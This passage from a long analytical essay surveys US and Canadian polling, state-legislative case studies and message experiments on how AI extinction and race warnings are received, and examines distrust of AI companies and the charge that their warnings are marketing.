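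The same survey also included a question about regulation that did not name a politician. Seventy-seven percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a *New York Times*/Siena poll, whereas AP-NORC found the parties about level and more people trusting neither. Republicans also seem undecided about Trump's AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, and 42 percent weren't sure. While 73 percent put safety first themselves, they were more likely to think that Trump put innovation first (42 percent) than safety (28 percent).

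Republicans and Democrats have also split in their views of AI companies. In the 2024 Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in America, the two groups rated AI companies about equally. The Washington Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also became more popular among Republicans relative to Democrats.

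Anthropic, new to the ranking in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point between the parties. Earlier that year Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, after it refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The small gap suggests that Republicans don't just copy the president's opinions, since they would then have rated Anthropic much lower than Democrats did. But many may not have heard about the dispute, and a single year's result can't show whether the company's standing among Republicans had fallen.

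Few Republicans trust the industry on safety, despite its better reputation among them. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* describes a December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Only 18 percent of Republicans and 8 percent of Democrats trusted companies to give safety enough priority. Most Republicans (74 percent) and Democrats (81 percent) said big technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

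### How state legislators came to divide over AI

Legislators had to take positions on AI before either party had a settled line. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) used this period to study how an issue becomes partisan. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators. They also traced the history of AI legislation in four cases, from three states, between 2019 and 2022.

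Sixty-five percent of the legislators who replied wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Among them, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what to do. Among Democrats, 67 percent favored formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight or self-regulation. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of building the government's expertise in AI. On autonomous weapons, 65 percent of Democrats thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

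Jacobson and colleagues propose four "partisan triggers" that can turn a new issue into a party fight: how advocates define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue gets attached to. The legislative histories show how these triggers work.

In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that assesses whether a defendant should be released before trial. Supporters first warned about racial bias, but opponents disputed that it existed. The Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead, because nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. Legislators removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously. The bail industry, whose business the software threatened, had helped write the bill.

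In Illinois, Republican support for AI regulation varied with the policy tool. In 2019 both parties supported a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race to the state. A small bloc of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

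Colorado passed a law on AI in insurance pricing along party lines in 2021, and a law on facial recognition with Republican support in 2022. Civil rights and consumer groups testified for the insurance law, insurers and chambers of commerce asked legislators to reject or heavily amend it, and no academics testified. The facial recognition law paused purchases of the technology by police and public schools. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it. Including schools also kept the debate from becoming another argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping", meaning that advocates look for the policy area where their proposal will meet the least resistance.

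The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. Colorado's two laws differed in the problem, the witnesses and the area of policy, so comparing them can't show which difference won over the Republicans. The study covered only laws that passed, which leaves out any bill that failed because of partisanship. None of the laws concerned extinction or an AI arms race, and all of them passed before ChatGPT was released.

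Jacobson and colleagues also warn that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accept a weak rule to avoid a strong one and Democrats accept it as a first step. This could explain much of the cross-party support for safety standards in national polls.

### Would warnings about a race set off the same triggers?

Defining the problem as losing control of AI is fairly safe politically. The issue is new, neither party is identified with it, and most Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll said that keeping AI under human control was highly important. But a warning about a race also has to mention the rival, China, and opponents of the warning can then define the problem as losing the race, which matters more to Republicans.

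Environmental arguments about AI appeal more to Democrats. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, found a 13-point party gap in concern about AI's environmental impact in 2025, the smallest for any industry in the poll. In an Associated Press poll published on 16 September 2026, about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned, according to Common Dreams. Yet about 60 percent of voters, regardless of party, supported limits on new data centres, so an environmental argument doesn't always lose Republican support.

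The remedies look more likely to cause a split. People who warn about a race usually want binding limits and international coordination, and Republican legislators were less supportive of both formal regulation and advice from international bodies. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, introduced in September 2026, is far stricter than a notification rule. Giving outside evaluators access to AI companies, as Amodei suggests, is much closer to the measures that passed with votes from both parties.

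Republican legislators ranked private companies far higher than Democrats did as sources to listen to. Company heads are now among those asking for restraint, which ought to help the warnings gain a hearing with Republicans. However, the companies in Colorado and Idaho were protecting their existing business, and legislators are less used to a company asking for limits on its own product.

Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, have tried to keep the issue from becoming partisan. On 15 September they headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington where speakers called for a much stronger response to AI. Republican voters could therefore hear opposite views from Trump and a prominent figure in his movement. This might be one reason so many of them were unsure about Trump's AI policy, but none of these polls included a question about Bannon.

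Some of the alliance's supporters were less careful to avoid partisanship. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen said that AI "should not be a partisan issue", but in the same message he accused technology investors of paying for Trump's return to office in exchange for "a free hand on AI policy". Sanders blamed Congress under both parties, then called the president's ignorance "truly embarrassing". A Republican listener could easily take the warning as another attack on Trump, whatever the merits of these charges.

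Election campaigns give the parties another reason to diverge on AI. PJ Media's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), a conservative column hostile to the warnings, reported that Barack Obama wanted Democrats to emphasise AI regulation in the midterms. It also said support for data centres could hurt both a Republican senator in Ohio and a Democratic House candidate in New York, so local opposition hadn't yet divided neatly by party.

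### Evidence from Canada

Little evidence exists on party divisions outside the United States. The best available evidence is a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by the political scientist Sophie Borwein and colleagues. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they asked what AI would do to prices, product quality and jobs, then used a statistical method to sort people with similar beliefs into four groups. Some expected AI to help workers and consumers, while others expected companies to replace workers and keep the gains.

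These beliefs correlated with people's political preferences and predicted which policies they wanted. Those who felt threatened favoured measures to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and other help for workers. The researchers think politicians could easily exploit this division. But their survey was about economics, and a Canadian who expects AI to lower prices may still fear that people will lose control of it.

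### Did Republicans follow the president?

Trump called the danger a "hoax" in the week of 14 September 2026, and commentators soon repeated the message. PJ Media called the remark leadership and compared fear of AI to the Salem witch trials, but conceded that majorities of both parties thought AI could destroy humanity. If partisan cues change opinions quickly, Republicans should have become less worried in the following days.

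The polls don't allow a reliable comparison of Republican opinion before and after the remark. In July, 84 percent of Republicans saw at least some risk to society, and just after the remark 29 percent called the risks very serious. The questions set different thresholds, and many people who see some risk would never have called it very serious. Public First's interviews ran from 13 to 15 September, overlapping with the news, so they can't serve as a clear "before" or "after".

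The later polls do show that Republicans didn't abandon the worry en masse. In late September, about half still said that AI was developing too fast. Quinnipiac's national figure on harm in daily life also held steady, but a national figure can hide shifts within a party. If Republicans are a third of adults, a 6-point drop among them would lower the total by only 2 points, and a rise among Democrats could cancel that out.

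A better design would interview the same people before and after the remark. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) re-interviewed 1,241 of its respondents, which avoids comparing different samples, but it finished on 19 July, two months before the remark. The earlier polls weren't free of cues either. Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris in 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

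Even matched polls couldn't isolate the effect of the president's words. In the same few weeks, voters also heard about Amodei's call to slow down, Sanders's bill and Bannon's speech, all during a midterm campaign. Comparing Republicans who heard the "hoax" remark with those who missed it wouldn't help much, because people who follow the news closely enough to hear it probably differ from those who don't. An experiment could isolate the effect by randomly choosing who sees the remark. Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must then come from the remark.

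## Experiments that vary the message or the messenger

Researchers have randomly varied what people read about AI, including how alarming the text is, whether it urges the United States to beat China, and whose name is on it. No published experiment appears to have tested Trump's "hoax" remark in this way. Alarming texts usually make people rate the danger somewhat higher, but few of the experiments concern racing, and hardly any change the speaker while keeping the words the same.

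### How much a warning changes belief

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' views of it. The study paid Americans to read a packet of articles about AI and answer questions before and after. Among 718 readers, the human terms made little or no difference. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, including a claim that AI might soon rival nuclear weapons in power, and their views of AI changed substantially. Avoiding human terms may make writing about AI more accurate, but it probably wouldn't change many readers' minds.

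Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, so their participants read more carefully than most people read the news.

Shorter arguments have much weaker effects. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or take away most of its power, read one of eleven short texts, and then gave a new estimate. Twenty percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. One text was a dummy, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, so the ratings must contain a lot of noise.

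In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of only 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. AI Impacts calls the whole exercise "small and scrappy", but the result is a reason to be careful with experiments in which people read only a warning, because in real life someone usually replies to it. The text on "multiagent dynamics", probably the closest of the eleven to a race warning, was among the least effective, but only about 45 people read each text.

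For *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, the Existential Risk Observatory tested news articles and videos on 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. The study had no control group of people who answered the questions twice without seeing a warning, and the organisation campaigns to reduce such risks.

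A survey at Harvard has the same weakness. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke there for about 13 minutes on why superintelligence could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put common objections to him for 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

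The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of respondents didn't change their answer. The median moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, but that shift looks larger than it may have been because respondents could only choose among seven broad ranges. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

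People who find the idea ridiculous mostly don't attend evening talks about it. Before the talk, this audience's median estimate was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The results therefore can't show how a sceptical audience, or even an ordinary one, would react to the same talk. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys, and those who were unimpressed may have been less likely to complete the second.

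Without a control group, it's hard to tell how much of the shift came from Soares's arguments. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even anonymously, and some people change their answer whenever they get a second chance to think. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure. They gave the second survey right after the event, so nobody knows whether the new estimates lasted.

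### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best test of the objection that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

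In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with a few lines of text under each, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's present harms, another about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content more than in tone. The first experiment, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the last, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

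In the first experiment, people rated on a five-point scale how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. The extinction headlines raised ratings of existential risk by 0.28 points in that experiment and by 0.25 in the last one. Ratings of present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the last, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, those ratings should have dropped.

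Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In the second experiment they asked about the two separately, on ten-point scales, and got the one result that favours the objection. People who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did. The same headlines seemed to make people think those harms were *more* likely, by 0.36 points. But Hoes and Gilardi were testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, a few results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, neither result was significant, and only the drop in impact came close. The last and largest experiment found no significant effect on either measure.

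This is good evidence against the idea that people can only worry about so much, so that fear of extinction makes them worry less about bias or job losses. In every group, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. But they read a handful of headlines once and answered immediately, so the results can't show what effect years of such coverage might have.

The experiments don't test whether warnings about distant dangers distract legislators, editors and research funders from current ones. Many critics worry more about these groups, which have limited time and money, than about ordinary readers. A parliamentary committee can't hold hearings on every danger that a survey respondent can rate highly. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussing distant dangers doesn't automatically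 make people less alert to current ones.

### Why extinction messages may fail to mobilise people

People can believe a warning without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction is the wrong subject for anyone who wants the public to act. They are advocates (Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation), and the paper's stated aim is to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. They take the danger of extinction seriously but advise campaigners to begin with jobs and children, then use the resulting pressure to win rules that also guard against catastrophe.

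A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. For each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

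The method ranks messages against each other, so one theme had to come last even if all 18 messages were persuasive. Nobody signed or wrote anything. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower the result for the whole theme, as one mental health message did ("AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore").

Even the success of the jobs messages is not entirely clear. People in the foundation's focus groups cared about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. However, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) summarises an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a replacement for workers raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

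Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages might fail. One is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they respond by defending their self-esteem and existing views. On this account, a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention but be easy to dismiss.

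The idea that reminders of death put people off fits the evidence rather badly. Participants who read about extinction in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated the danger higher, whereas a defensive reaction should have lowered their rating or left it unchanged. The theme of children did well in Seismic's own test, which Trippenbach and colleagues link to news of teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The theme of weapons of mass destruction also did better than existential risk. Both themes bring death to mind, so they should have done badly too. Avoidance could still explain why people who accept the danger don't dwell on it, but nobody has shown that for AI.

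Another reason people dismiss these warnings is that they underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles ten times becomes about a thousand times larger, but most people guess far less. Warnings about recursive self-improvement depend on this kind of growth, so a scenario in which AI goes from useful to uncontrollable within a few years may feel like fiction. This might explain why people doubt that AI will advance so quickly, but it explains less about doubts that AI could ever surpass people. Those doubts weren't very common even in 2023, when the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 67 percent of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than humans.

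The last reason Trippenbach and colleagues give is that people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. They acknowledge that they inferred all three barriers from research on other subjects. The closest test of the last one also concerns other subjects. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built an AI system that helps people write a story about how a policy failure would affect them personally. One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about cuts to medical training grants, and those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist. In another, with 894 participants, the story was about a cyberattack on satellites.

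People who wrote their own story felt that the risk was closer to them than did people who read an expert's story on the same topic, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.) Support for satellite security rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. When Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the science group with people who had written about something unrelated, the difference was 0.10 and could have been due to chance.

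A personal story can therefore make a distant risk feel near without reliably changing what people want done about it. In both experiments, the effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the topic, much as they were at Harvard. But the technique may work less well in warnings about extinction, because most people can picture a delayed appointment more easily than a machine takeover.

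### How the wording of a pause affects support

The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause led to some early tests of wording. YouGov first asked 20,810 American adults about the pause in a question that mentioned the letter's signatories and their fears but no opposing argument. It then tested whether this wording had influenced the result by randomly assigning the 1,000 adult citizens in a second poll, held from 7 to 11 April, to one of three versions of the question. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version later that month.

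| Poll | What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | More than 1,000 technology leaders and their fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | The same | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll | The leaders' fears, and critics who said the letter overstated the risks | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | "Some" technology leaders in favour, others against | 51% | 25% |

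Only the three rows from YouGov's second poll form an experiment. About 330 people answered each version, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Support was 1 point lower in the version that added the critics' reply, which suggests that a single sentence calling the warning exaggerated dissuaded few people. But the sentence was polite and named no critic, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of ridicule.

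The two YouGov polls differ by 8 points on an identical question, more than the three wordings differ from each other. The second poll came later, covered only citizens and asked different questions beforehand, and any of these differences could have affected the result. Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, which 20 percent chose. That could account for much of the lower support in its poll, even if people's views were the same. The public had only just heard of a pause when these polls were taken, so the exact levels of support are mainly of historical interest.

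### Describing AI as a race with China

The most relevant experiment on racing is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report. Researchers told all their American respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles. The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead and quoted a senior National Security Council official. The second warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

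Respondents then said whether they agreed with two statements. One favoured more investment in military AI, even if this made the race worse. The other favoured working with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. It didn't noticeably increase support for cooperation. The race-to-win article changed little, perhaps because everyone, including the control group, had already read that a race was under way. Without a group that hadn't read this, the experiment can't show how people react when someone first describes AI development as a race.

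Respondents saw little conflict between arming and cooperating. Their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of –0.05, where –1 would mean that everyone who favoured one opposed the other. People who had read the article quoting Musk were more likely to treat the two as alternatives. GovAI interprets this result as a sign that a race warning may work partly by pointing out a trade-off people hadn't noticed. But the warning was about war and military AI, and someone persuaded by it might still think that losing control of a superintelligence is science fiction.

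In *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe a field experiment that tried to interest American state legislators in AI policy. In late 2021, they sent about 7,300 legislators one of six emails each, assigned at random. Some emails told a story about growing competition between the United States and China, while others told the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Other legislators received factual information or, as a control, only a description of the organisation behind the email.

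In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) recorded whether legislators clicked on the material, or registered for or attended a webinar. Stories increased engagement by 34 percent over the control email, and factual information increased it by 28 percent. Emails about economics and competition did no better than emails about ethics and social harm among legislators of either party. A campaigner evidently doesn't need to mention China to interest a legislator. But a click shows only curiosity, and a legislator could conclude from the story about China either that the race is dangerous or that America must win it.

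Pollsters have also put the race-to-win argument to voters. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), majorities were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation but still favoured regulation. These polls don't show how many people the argument wins over, because they had no randomly chosen group that never heard it.

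### Attaching a party's name to a warning

No published experiment appears to put a Democrat's name and a Republican's name on the same warning about an AI race. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes fairly close. Participants were told about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates and asked, among other things, whether powerful AI systems should be paused immediately. This design can show whether people excuse AI misuse by their own side. But it varies the party of the person misusing AI, not the person giving the warning, and a Republican who excuses a Republican's deepfake might still listen to a Republican who warns about superintelligence.

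Other evidence is only suggestive. *Support for AI Development* (2024) tracked opinion daily and shows Republicans' support for AI development overtaking Democrats' in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. It suggests that people may support powerful technologies more when their own party holds power. This differs from copying a leader's opinion because it could happen even if the leader never mentioned AI. The timing fits both explanations, as well as others, such as new products that happened to appeal more to Republicans.

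A newer experiment, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, was due to run from 21 August to 1 November 2026. The researchers prompt people to think about one side of their identity, such as their economic position, and then ask them to divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. This could help explain how AI becomes attached to existing political loyalties, but it wouldn't show what happens when a party leader endorses a warning or calls it a hoax.

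### Changing who gives the warning

To test how much accusations about a speaker's motives affect belief in a warning about an AI arms race, researchers would have to give people the same warning and attribute it to different speakers, such as a chief executive, a former employee, an independent scientist and a government official. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The closest AI study is about the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short positive or negative text about AI's energy use, attributed to a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from –100 to 100. The positive texts raised the rating by about 21 points, and the negative ones lowered it by about 29. The messenger made little difference. The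 negative text lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 from a journalist, and the messenger significantly affected only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges.

The negative texts discussed only energy and emissions, but they also made people about 11 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. This suggests that criticizing AI on one issue can make people distrust it more broadly.

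Brodeur and colleagues also cite a study of home heating, in which the framing of the message affected people's choices but the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness did not. Home heating is only an analogy for AI, and neither experiment included a messenger who stood to profit from being believed, which is the feature that matters most here. The messengers in the other experiment, a scientist and a journalist reporting what scientists found, also aren't very different from each other.

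Readers rely more on the source when they can't judge the content. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an earlier study of 10,195 people in 24 countries, who read obscure, profound-sounding statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. On a seven-point credibility scale, they gave the scientist 4.34 and the spiritual leader 3.69 for the same words. The analogy with AI is loose, since race warnings aren't meaningless. But most readers can't check whether a company is cutting its safety work, so they may rely on the speaker more than they would for a claim about electricity use.

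The effect of a source can also depend on whom the audience already distrusts. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) tested warnings attached to false information in an experiment with 2,049 people, varying whether the warning came from the platform, other users, fact checkers or an AI system. All four reduced trust in the false information. AI warnings worked best among people with little trust in news organisations, while people with high trust responded about equally to all four. By analogy, a chief executive's name on a warning could have an average effect close to zero because it persuades some listeners and makes others suspicious.

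Appeals to expert opinion have not worked well in the few tests so far. In the AI Impacts survey, the argument that experts take extinction seriously was the least effective of the arguments tested at raising people's estimates of the risk. The number in the text may explain this better than distrust of experts does. The text gave 5 percent as an example of the risk that experts see, while participants' own estimates averaged 24 percent, so some may have learned that experts were less worried than they were.

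Some surveys compare statements by real public figures, but the wording varies along with the speaker. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports on a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. Voters agreed more with Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI must be designed for the human good, and with Republican senator Josh Hawley's statement that it is a threat, than with investor Marc Andreessen's statement that it may be one of the best things people have ever produced. Hardly anyone would object to the Pope's statement, whoever made it. The GovAI experiment has the same problem, because the articles quoting Musk and Hawking also made different appeals.

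A proper test would also need to measure trust and belief separately. A chief executive's name might lower trust without lowering belief, as Karpf's reply to Amodei suggests. It might even raise belief among people who think an executive wouldn't call their own product dangerous unless it were.

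## Distrust of AI companies and the charge that warnings are marketing

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, and some of those people now say AI is dangerous. That distrust could lead a listener to conclude either that the government should regulate AI companies or that their leaders are exaggerating the danger and should be ignored. Polls show strong demand for regulation. The suspicion that the warnings are a sales pitch is easiest to find among investors, politicians and academics.

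### How much people trust the companies

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 45 percent of adults did not trust the leaders of AI companies at all. Another 29 percent answered "not so much", and only 3 percent trusted them a lot.

This distrust dates back to at least July 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reports that 82 percent of the 1,001 voters YouGov surveyed that month for the AI Policy Institute didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. The figure probably overstates general distrust, because someone could think well of an executive and still not want companies to regulate themselves.

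Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but higher than in 2023 or 2024. This covers businesses of every kind, including those that use AI but don't develop it. Among adults under 30, the share who trusted businesses fell from 30 to 20 percent in a year. Republicans were the most trusting group, but their figure also fell, from 41 to 35 percent.

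Many people want regulation because they distrust the companies. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask more than 1,100 Americans what they would tell the heads of the biggest AI companies. One woman wanted strict government rules and no role for the companies, because "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits". The participants had chosen to talk to an AI interviewer, so they don't represent the public, but national polls have found similar views. In March, Quinnipiac found that 76 percent thought businesses weren't open enough about their use of AI, and 74 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate it. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, according to The Straits Times, most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

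Distrust of the companies doesn't seem to stop most people from believing in the danger. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in AI leaders and 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These figures add up to 147 percent, so at least 47 percent of adults must have given both answers. That is nearly two-thirds of the distrustful group, even if the overlap was as small as it could be. By the same arithmetic, at least four in five of them supported mandatory safety standards. (Sampling error could shift these minimums by several points.)

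These people may not have believed the *companies'* warnings, though. They could have become worried through scientists, films or their own experience with chatbots. None of these polls measured whether people believe AI executives who warn of danger.

### What critics accuse the companies of

Critics who question the motives behind AI warnings make at least three different charges, and each needs different evidence. In 2023, the law professor Ryan Calo set out two of them in Undark, responding to a statement on extinction risk that many AI executives had signed.

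The marketing charge is that a company advertises its product's power by calling it dangerous, which makes businesses fear being left behind if they don't buy it and governments fear losing to China. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) adds that such talk helps with fundraising by suggesting that only a few companies can build the technology safely. Anthropic, which argues that careful developers should reach powerful AI before careless ones do, raised $30 billion in February 2026.

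Calo argues that the warnings are a distraction, because talking about a hypothetical catastrophe costs a company less than fixing biased systems, surveillance or energy use. He thinks most of the signatories are genuinely worried and doesn't accuse them of lying. The third version of the marketing charge is regulatory capture, in which a company uses fear to get the rules it wants.

The marketing charge is hard to reconcile with another common complaint, that the warnings are ruining AI's reputation. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the investor Gavin Baker blaming Amodei for public hostility that makes business harder for AI companies. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the backlash "extremely hurtful" and blamed "doomers", according to Futurism. Axios reports that several AI chief executives privately feared a movement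 to ban AI. Both complaints could be right if talk of danger attracts investors and repels consumers, but it would be strange for companies to choose a marketing strategy that raises money by losing public support.

Few heads of the largest technology companies have said outright that AI could cause extinction, which is not what we would expect if such warnings helped sell AI. When The Obsolete Newsletter collected their statements in 2024, Elon Musk was the only one who had. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the danger overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven.

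Perhaps dramatic warnings help a start-up attract money and staff but are unnecessary for a large company. OpenAI's history fits this fairly well. In 2015, before he co-founded the company, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In his 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age", the only downside he specified was disruption to jobs. A reader of The Obsolete Newsletter commented that Altman seems to have hyped the risk to win support, then dropped it once safety got in the way of profit. The newsletter's writer guesses that Altman meant what he wrote in 2015, and that pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators later changed his tone. Both explanations give at least as much reason to doubt his later optimism as his earlier alarm.

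The record gives less support to the charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms. When Altman testified to Congress in 2023, he listed concerns about privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects. He didn't mention extinction, according to *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for the book that Soares co-wrote. An executive trying to distract legislators from present harms would have emphasized extinction instead. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also found no sign that extinction headlines distract ordinary readers. Calo makes a better point about how companies respond to concrete rules, which is that Altman signed the extinction statement but also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if regulation there became too burdensome.

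### Holding models back

Besides issuing warnings, AI companies have sometimes withheld a model. This looks like better evidence of sincerity than a warning alone, but how much better depends on what they lost by delaying the release.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It published only a small version at first, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full version in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers dismissed the episode as a publicity stunt.

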